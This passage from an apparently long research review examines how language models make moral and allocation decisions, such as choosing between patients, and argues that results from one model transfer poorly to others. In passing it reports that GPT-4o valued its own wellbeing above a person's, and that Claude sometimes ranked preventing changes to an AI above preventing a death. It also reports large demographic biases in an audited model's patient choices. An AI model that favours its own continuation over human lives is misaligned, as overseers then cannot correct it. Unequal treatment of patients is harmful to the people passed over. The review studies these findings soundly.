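| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Before training, the models did little better than chance at predicting which of two patients a person would choose. After training, Qwen did about as well as the statistical methods. All three may be near the highest accuracy possible on this task, because the prompt described the patients but not the person deciding. If two people disagree about the same pair of patients, a single prediction must be wrong for one of them.

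The training also changed the models' priorities. Before it, they chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, but afterwards they did so about as often as people. They also became less likely to choose the patient with fewer dependents, which again brought them closer to people. Dickerson and colleagues compared each model before and after training, so the training must have caused these shifts.

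Training taught the models to flip the coin, which none had done before, but not when to flip it. After training, more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip the coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A hospital that checked only how often a trained model expressed indecision could easily miss this problem.

The experiment shows that training on a few thousand examples can change how a model weighs drinking and dependents. Similar training may not be why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku disagree about patients with children, since those models could have acquired their priorities at any stage of training. The test cases used the same three patient facts as the training examples, so the trained model's new priorities might not carry over to decisions about ventilators or housing.

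### Internal features linked to sharing

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activity instead of its training. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the dictator game, in which one player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The stranger cannot refuse, so a purely selfish player gives nothing.

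The researchers wrote two prompts that differed in one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% on average under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. With neither word, it gave 46.4%.

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks such a list down into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. If **h** is the list of numbers at the end of the prompt and **d**<sub>i</sub> is the direction in which feature *i* changes it, then the feature's score is

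score of feature *i* = (**h**<sub>generous</sub> − **h**<sub>selfish</sub>) · **d**<sub>i</sub>

A score far from zero means the feature lines up with the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept only features that scored strongly, and with the same sign, in the original pair of prompts and eight variations, to avoid features that depended on one wording. They then took the top 2,048, about one in 4,000 of all features.

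They grouped some of these features by the kind of task that activated them. One group of 327 was more active in tasks that need quick associations, such as judging the mood of a sentence. Another 328 were more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic problems.

To test whether the features affected giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but set the activity of selected features to its values under the selfish prompt. Replacing the reasoning features' activity lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Doing the same for the quick-association features lowered it by 1.0 point, and for an equally large random set of the remaining features by 0.6 points.

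The researchers also combined both groups' differences into a single direction, **f**, for each layer, and added a multiple of it to the model's activity:

**h**<sub>new</sub> = **h** + α**f**

α sets the strength and direction of the change. With a neutral prompt, positive values moved the model towards an equal split and negative values towards giving nothing. The same change also worked in other games. In the trust game, where a player invests money with a partner who may return some of it, the average investment was 16.4% without the change, 43.2% when α was 1 and 2.8% when α was −1. The model's answers to three numerical trick questions stayed almost the same, so the change was not simply making every number larger.

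These features therefore influence how this model shares money, although "altruism" may be too narrow a name for them. Positive values of α also made the model require higher offers when it could accept or refuse a split, which looks more like concern for fairness than generosity.

The model was dividing money between itself and a stranger, so the same features may not affect its choice between two patients. The study also covers only one model. To explain why two models differ, researchers would have to find corresponding features in both and show that changing them makes the models' choices more similar.

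### Model size

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. These dilemmas concern who is spared, so they are a near relative of allocation decisions. For each model, Takemoto estimated how much nine factors, such as age and the number of people, affected its choices, then measured its distance *D* from the average human answers. With *S* for the number of parameters,

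*D* ∝ *S*<sup>−0.10</sup>

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people's judgements, since 10<sup>−0.10</sup> is about 0.79. The trend remained when Takemoto allowed for differences between model families. But larger models in a family also tend to have more training, and Takemoto acknowledges that the study does not isolate the effect of size.

Part of the trend could come from how small models process the prompt. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier experiment of Takemoto's with a small Llama 2 model. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all the model's apparent preferences. The newer study builds on the earlier method. If labels affect larger models less, those models could appear closer to people without having different values.

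By contrast, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models moved away from human answers as they became more capable. It used a different measure, based on broad moral concerns such as care and loyalty, so both results could be right.

The kidney training experiment included two sizes of the same model, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. The larger model predicted people's choices between two patients better than the smaller one, by 1.7 points before training and 2.8 points after. With 1,320 test decisions, either difference could be due to chance. For decisions with a coin flip, the smaller model did slightly better than the larger one after training.

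### Reasoning before answering

Switching reasoning on and off is the most controlled comparison available for commercial models, because the weights stay the same. Madur gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times in each mode, and compared each model's majority answers between the two modes.

| | Majority answers that changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
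| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes are probably chance, since a model's three answers to the same scenario in the same mode differed for up to seven scenarios. Claude's stability is also weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because Claude wrote so little reasoning. Madur could not switch Gemini's reasoning off completely, so the comparison for Gemini was between minimal and low reasoning.

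On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, reasoning brought them somewhat closer together. But Madur selected those scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so some of the increase in agreement would probably have occurred anyway. Across all the scenarios, agreement hardly changed.

Reasoning affects the moral judgements of different models differently. In the kidney experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, it made two models in particular choose random allocation more often. It also raised responsibility ratings in five of the seven models, most of all in Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash. The ratings from Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite were almost unchanged or slightly lower.

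*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a game where four players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly. Asking it to reconsider its decision cut that rate by 57.7%, and asking it to reason step by step also reduced it sharply. GPT-4o has no separate reasoning mode, so it had to be prompted to reason. Reasoning that a model learned in training might have a different effect.

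### Successive versions

A new version of a model can have almost the same name as the last one but be entirely different inside. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked versions of Claude Opus to judge the same research papers, which resembles an allocation decision when a conference has few places. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

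Different prompts changed the size of the gap but did not remove it. With a one-line system prompt (the model's general instructions), the gap was 43 points. In both tests, the newer version rejected some papers that the older one had accepted, and it accepted no additional ones. The versions may therefore agree about which papers are better and differ only in how strict they are. Asking each version to choose between two papers would test this, because a stricter standard alone should not change which paper it prefers.

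The comparison rules out different papers and prompts as the cause, but it does not rule out any particular change in training. Broader trends across versions are also hard to interpret. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tend to follow moral rules more strictly than older ones. Takemoto found no effect of release date after accounting for model size, but 95% of the models in that study came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

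A model's answers can change even when its name does not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports such a shift in moral answers, but the researchers could not identify what had changed on the provider's side. When they repeated prompts two to four weeks later, Claude gave the same answers 97.5% to 98.8% of the time. A GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time, even though its prompts were repeated within days. A 10% change in answers would therefore be a warning sign that Claude had changed, but would be within the GPT model's usual variation.

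## What a result from one model can show about others

Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, audited one OpenAI model on 8 October 2025. The model made 30,618 choices, each between two patients, which is nearly ten times as many as the eight models in the household experiment made combined. The audit's results for this model are therefore very precise, which makes it a good test of how far such precision carries over to other models.

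### 30,618 choices by one model

The patients competed for seven kinds of help, including a place in a home monitoring programme, a fast appointment at a specialist clinic and a grant for rehabilitation equipment. Eight facts described each patient: age, gender, race, appearance, occupation, connections to hospital leaders, public visibility and donations. Race had four values and the other facts had three each, which gives 4 × 3<sup>7</sup> = 8,748 profiles. For each kind of help, the researchers put all the profiles into pairs. The prompt stated that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, and the model had to choose one patient and give each a priority score.

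The table shows how some of the facts affected a patient's chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical patient, averaged over both positions in the prompt.

| Patient | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in chance of selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.48 | +30.7 |
| Black | White | 8.07 | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | 4.83 | +12.8 |
| Woman | Man | 2.35 | +6.8 |
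| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | 0.68 | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 |
| Major donor | Non-donor | 0.09 | −18.0 |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 0.12 | −19.4 |
| High-status professional | Hourly or service worker | 0.06 | −19.5 |

An odds ratio of 16.48 would turn an even chance into a 94% chance. The predicted chance of the model choosing an Indigenous patient over a White one is lower, at 80.7%, because the model strongly favoured whichever patient was listed first, choosing Patient A in 76.6% of all pairs. A patient listed first would usually be chosen anyway, so a favourable fact adds little to that patient's chance.

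Most of these effects disadvantage privileged patients, whereas wealthy and well-connected patients often get special treatment in real hospitals. But unemployed patients did slightly worse than those in hourly or service work, so the model did not always favour those who were worse off. Gandhi and Balas think the lack of a lottery option in the prompt probably enlarged the effects, because a model that has to choose between equal patients may use any difference as a tie-breaker.

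The audit is strong evidence about this model. The 95% interval for Indigenous patients runs from 28.4 to 32.8 points. When the researchers repeated one prompt 30 times for each kind of help, the model gave its usual answer 92.9% of the time.

The audit provides less evidence about the model's successors. The name gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias that OpenAI can point at a newer model, so a hospital that sent the same prompts to the same name a year later might be using a different model. Gandhi and Balas therefore limit their findings to the behaviour they observed on that date.

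The audit found that a safety-trained model treated equal patients unequally, so safety training alone does not guarantee equal treatment by other developers' models. The audit cannot show whether those models favour the same patients, or by how much.

### Why more runs cannot replace more models

Suppose that a change of information, such as adding a patient's race, has an average effect of *μ* points across all the models of interest. The effect measured in run *r* of model *m* is then

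*y*<sub>mr</sub> = *μ* + *u*<sub>m</sub> + *e*<sub>mr</sub>

Here *u*<sub>m</sub> is the difference between this model's effect and the average, and *e*<sub>mr</sub> is the chance variation in one run. Let *w* be the standard deviation of the effect between models, and *s* the standard deviation between runs. An average over *M* models with *R* runs each contains *M* independent values of *u* but *MR* independent values of *e*, so

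variance of the estimate = *w*²/*M* + *s*²/(*MR*)

The next table uses the illustrative values *w* = 20 and *s* = 50. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two terms.

| Models | Runs per model | *w*²/*M* | *s*²/(*MR*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 400 | 250 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 400 | 31 | 20.8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 | 20.1 |
| 8 | 10 | 50 | 31 | 9.0 |

The second and fourth rows use the same total number of runs, but spreading them over eight models cuts the standard error by more than half. With one model, the standard error can't fall below 20, however many runs are used.

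A study of one model cannot show that this problem exists, because its average estimates *μ* + *u* and the data cannot separate the two. For a thousand runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of 50 ÷ √1,000, or 1.6 points, which is correct for the model tested but far too small for models in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly distinguishes the randomness in a model's responses, which repeated runs capture, from variation across a population.

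With several models, *w* can be estimated from how much their averages differ, after subtracting the part due to variation between runs. The estimate is rough when there are few models. For example, if eight models give an estimate of 20, and each has enough runs to make the variation between runs negligible, the 95% interval for *w* is about 13 to 41.

Someone choosing a model usually needs to predict the effect in that particular model, which is harder than predicting the average across models. Even if one model's effect has been measured almost perfectly, the difference between it and another model's effect has a standard deviation of √(*w*² + *w*²), or about 28 points when *w* is 20. The audit found an effect of 30.7 points in favour of Indigenous patients. If *w* is 20, effects are normally distributed and there is no other information, the chance that another model disfavoured these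 patients would be about one in seven. For the audit's effect of 6.8 points in favour of women, the chance of a reversal would be about two in five.

The effect also varies between cases. If its standard deviation across cases is *c*, and every model sees the same *K* cases, the variance of the estimate grows by *c*²/*K*. With *c* = 20 and ten cases, the standard error for eight models with ten runs each rises from 9.0 to 11.0. Adding models does not reduce the *c*²/*K* term. The audit had thousands of profiles but only seven kinds of help. Its odds ratio for Black patients ranged from 5.8 for specialist appointments to 14.2 for behavioural health services.

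The formula also treats models as independent draws, although many share training data or a developer. If the effects in any two models have a correlation of *ρ*, the first term becomes

*w*² × (1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *M*

With a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5 between models, eight models reduce this term only as much as 1.8 independent models would, and the standard error is 16.0 instead of 9.0. Eight versions from one model line could provide closer to the information of one independent model than of eight.

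Studies of other tasks suggest that differences between models can be large. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) compared how 20 models treated questions about converting from one religion to another. The pair of religions accounted for 30.2% of the variance, the model for 14.8%, and the interaction between pair and model for 21.1%. The models differed more in how they treated particular pairs than in their average scores. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models keep track of where information came from. The model accounted for 36% of the variance in one kind of error, but this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only six models.

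### Do capable models converge?

The case against relying on one model is stronger when *w* is larger. If all models responded alike, *w* would be zero and one model would be enough. Models often share trends. For example, three models tolerated more envy in fair division when avoiding it meant giving up more.

*Utility Engineering* makes a broader case for similarity. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*):

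P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) ÷ √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. If two outcomes have equal average utilities, each wins half the time.

The researchers then compared the lists of utilities from different models. The lists were more alike among models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the spread among models with similar scores also shrank as scores rose. The researchers suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes this convergence, but they did not test that explanation.

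Some of the convergence may come from noise. Weaker models choose less consistently, and this noise lowers their correlations, as noise did for the housing lists. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because 14 of the 33 chat models the paper lists are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and nine are versions of Meta's Llama.

A bigger difficulty is that two models can rank 500 very different outcomes similarly and still disagree about close decisions. For example, both can put an asteroid impact last and a cure for a disease near the top, but disagree about which of two patients should get a kidney. Similar answers to one prompt also don't show that models will respond alike when the prompt changes. In the caregiver experiment, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek responded differently to changes in the prompt. *Utility Engineering* varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels and found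 stable utilities, but it reports those checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two models from the same company.

### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* come from a single model. The researchers used GPT-4o's choices to work out how many lives in one country it treated as equal to one life in another. For each group *X*, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people:

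*U*<sub>X</sub>(*N*) = *a*<sub>X</sub> ln *N* + *b*<sub>X</sub>

GPT-4o assigned about the same utility to one Japanese life as to ten American lives, and to one atheist life as to ten Christian lives. It also assigned more utility to its own wellbeing than to that of a middle-class American.

These ratios depend heavily on how much the model cares about numbers. If two groups have the same slope *a*, then

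*N*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *N*<sub>2</sub> = e<sup>(*b*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>)/*a*</sup>

Suppose *b* is 0.46 higher for the second group. If *a* is 0.2, the model values ten lives in the first group the same as one in the second. If *a* is 0.8, the ratio is only 1.8 to one. A ratio of ten to one can therefore mean that a model strongly prefers one group, or that it has a mild preference and barely distinguishes between saving one person and saving ten.

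Critics also objected that the prompt was ambiguous. It presented two "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model would prefer. A model could read this as a choice of whom to save or as a question about which news is better. The news that a thousand people in a country were saved from a terminal illness also implies that a thousand people there were terminally ill, and the prompt did not say what happened to the people in the other option. The researchers replied that the comparison of lives makes the alternatives clear enough. In an informal rerun that stated who would die under each option, GPT-4o's preferences between countries became much weaker.

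*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested a different feature of the prompt, the forced choice. It asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same countries on a rating scale, in both directions and three times each. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but a ranking of countries reappeared without one.

Both answers could be useful to someone deploying the model. The ranking may never affect anyone if the system allows a neutral answer or a lottery, but a weak preference can decide every close case if the model must name someone. The social-status audit can be read the same way.

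*Utility Engineering* also provides evidence that forced choices can hide indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as a learned way to express indifference, because averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the order effect were merely a bias. The audited model's frequent choice of Patient A could likewise reflect either indifference or a bias.

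### Later tests across models

The forum post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* summarises results from a blogger, writing as Arctotherium, who applied a similar method to newer models. Most of the models valued White people's lives below those of other groups and men's lives below women's, the same direction as in the audit. Grok 4 Fast was the exception, with roughly equal values across race and sex. The size of the differences varied widely between models. GPT-5 treated all non-White groups almost equally and valued White lives at a twentieth as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued White lives at an eighth of Black lives and an eighteenth of South Asian ones. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano were grouped separately from GPT-5, so results for GPT-5 did not carry over even to smaller models with the same name.

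The direction of other comparisons also varied between models. DeepSeek V3.1 was the only model to value native-born Americans above several groups of immigrants. Wording also had a large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest among the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from last, although the two terms describe largely the same people. The method is close to that of *Utility Engineering*, so the same problems with ambiguity and forced choice probably apply.

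*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how often models' decisions in moral dilemmas were biased for or against people of different backgrounds. For Black people, the net bias was +1.4 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, −2.4 in DeepSeek V3.2 and −6.7 in Gemini 3 Flash. For Hispanic people, it was negative in all three models, ranging from −3.3 to −15.8. None of these models came close to the 16-point advantage that Black patients had in the audit. The task and the models both differed from the audit's, so either could explain the difference in results.

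*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested the same five models while changing the task around the question. The models compared 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money and AI shutdown, either with no stated purpose or while preparing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. On average, the rankings from two contexts had a correlation of 0.96, but the results for each model suggest less stability.

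| | Outcomes that changed rank between contexts | Lowest correlation for human-life outcomes | Median ratio of highest to lowest exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 0.68 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 0.59 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 0.42 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 0.87 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 0.96 | 3.68 |

Claude ranked human-life outcomes in nearly the same order in every context, while Qwen's order changed considerably. A test of only one of these models would therefore suggest the wrong conclusion about how stable the other's rankings are. However, Claude's exchange rates across all 50 outcomes varied the most.

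The context sometimes determined how Claude ranked very serious outcomes. For six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also compared the effect of context with that of chance in a related test of country preferences with Llama 3.3 70B. They found statistically significant differences in 37% of comparisons between contexts, against 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in temperature.

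### Which generalisations survive

The best-supported finding across models is that their pairwise choices are coherent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted separate rankings for seven newer models in four areas: religions, countries, animal species and policies. Each of the 28 rankings correctly predicted at least 88.9% of the choices not used to fit it, and the average was 94.4%. This shows that each model has a fairly consistent order, but the orders could still differ between models.

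Broad priorities also carry over quite well. Models generally rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. The effects of more specific social facts sometimes have the same direction across models, but four models shared a preference for caregivers that was weak or absent in four newer ones. A shared direction is therefore only a reasonable first guess about an untested model.

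Effect sizes, exchange rates and the ranking of closely matched options transfer poorly from one model to another. They also matter most in allocation decisions, because the people concerned often have similar claims and a small difference in weight can change who receives the good.

Even within one model, a coherent ranking of outcomes may not carry over to other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was the best. Other models judged the work without knowing the outcome. Work done for outcomes that the writer ranked highly won 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect better work. The experiment concerns effort, not allocation,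 but it is a reason to test a model on the actual task instead of inferring its behaviour from abstract choices.

### What a sound study varies and reports

The right study design depends on who will use the result. A hospital that has already chosen a model only needs results for that model, so it should test many realistic cases and repeat the test after every update. It doesn't need to estimate *w*. A researcher studying language models in general needs to test several models from different developers, and should treat results from closely related models as partly overlapping evidence.

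A study should give the settings, the date of testing and, where the developer offers one, a dated version of each model. If it gives only an alias, readers cannot check later whether a difference comes from a new prompt or a new model. Gandhi and Balas recommend tracking versions for this reason, and also recommend testing several model families and randomising patient order.

Researchers should give every model the same cases in every information condition, present each pair in both orders, and repeat each prompt a few times. Another condition could allow a lottery or a neutral answer, to show which preferences appear only when the model has to choose.

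Such a study need not be larger than the audit. Eight models, four conditions, 100 pairs of people, two orders and four runs would take

8 × 4 × 100 × 2 × 4 = 25,600 choices

That is about 5,000 fewer than Gandhi and Balas collected from one model, and it would still give 800 choices for each model in each condition.

Statistical models can estimate an average effect and how much it varies between language models, but they need data from enough language models. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, the researchers tried to let the effects of context vary by language model. The fits were singular, meaning that the data could not support all the variances and correlations in the statistical model. With a small panel, it is safer to estimate the effect for each language model separately and describe the spread within the panel, without claiming that it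 is the same across all language models.

The results for each model should come before any average, because opposite effects can cancel out. In *DEPART* (2026), a study of models' performance across languages, how finely a model splits up words had different effects in different models, and the pooled effect was close to zero. For an allocation study, the main table would have a row for each model and a column for each information condition, followed by the change between conditions and its uncertainty. The average can come next, with the number of models that changed in each direction and the estimated spread between models.
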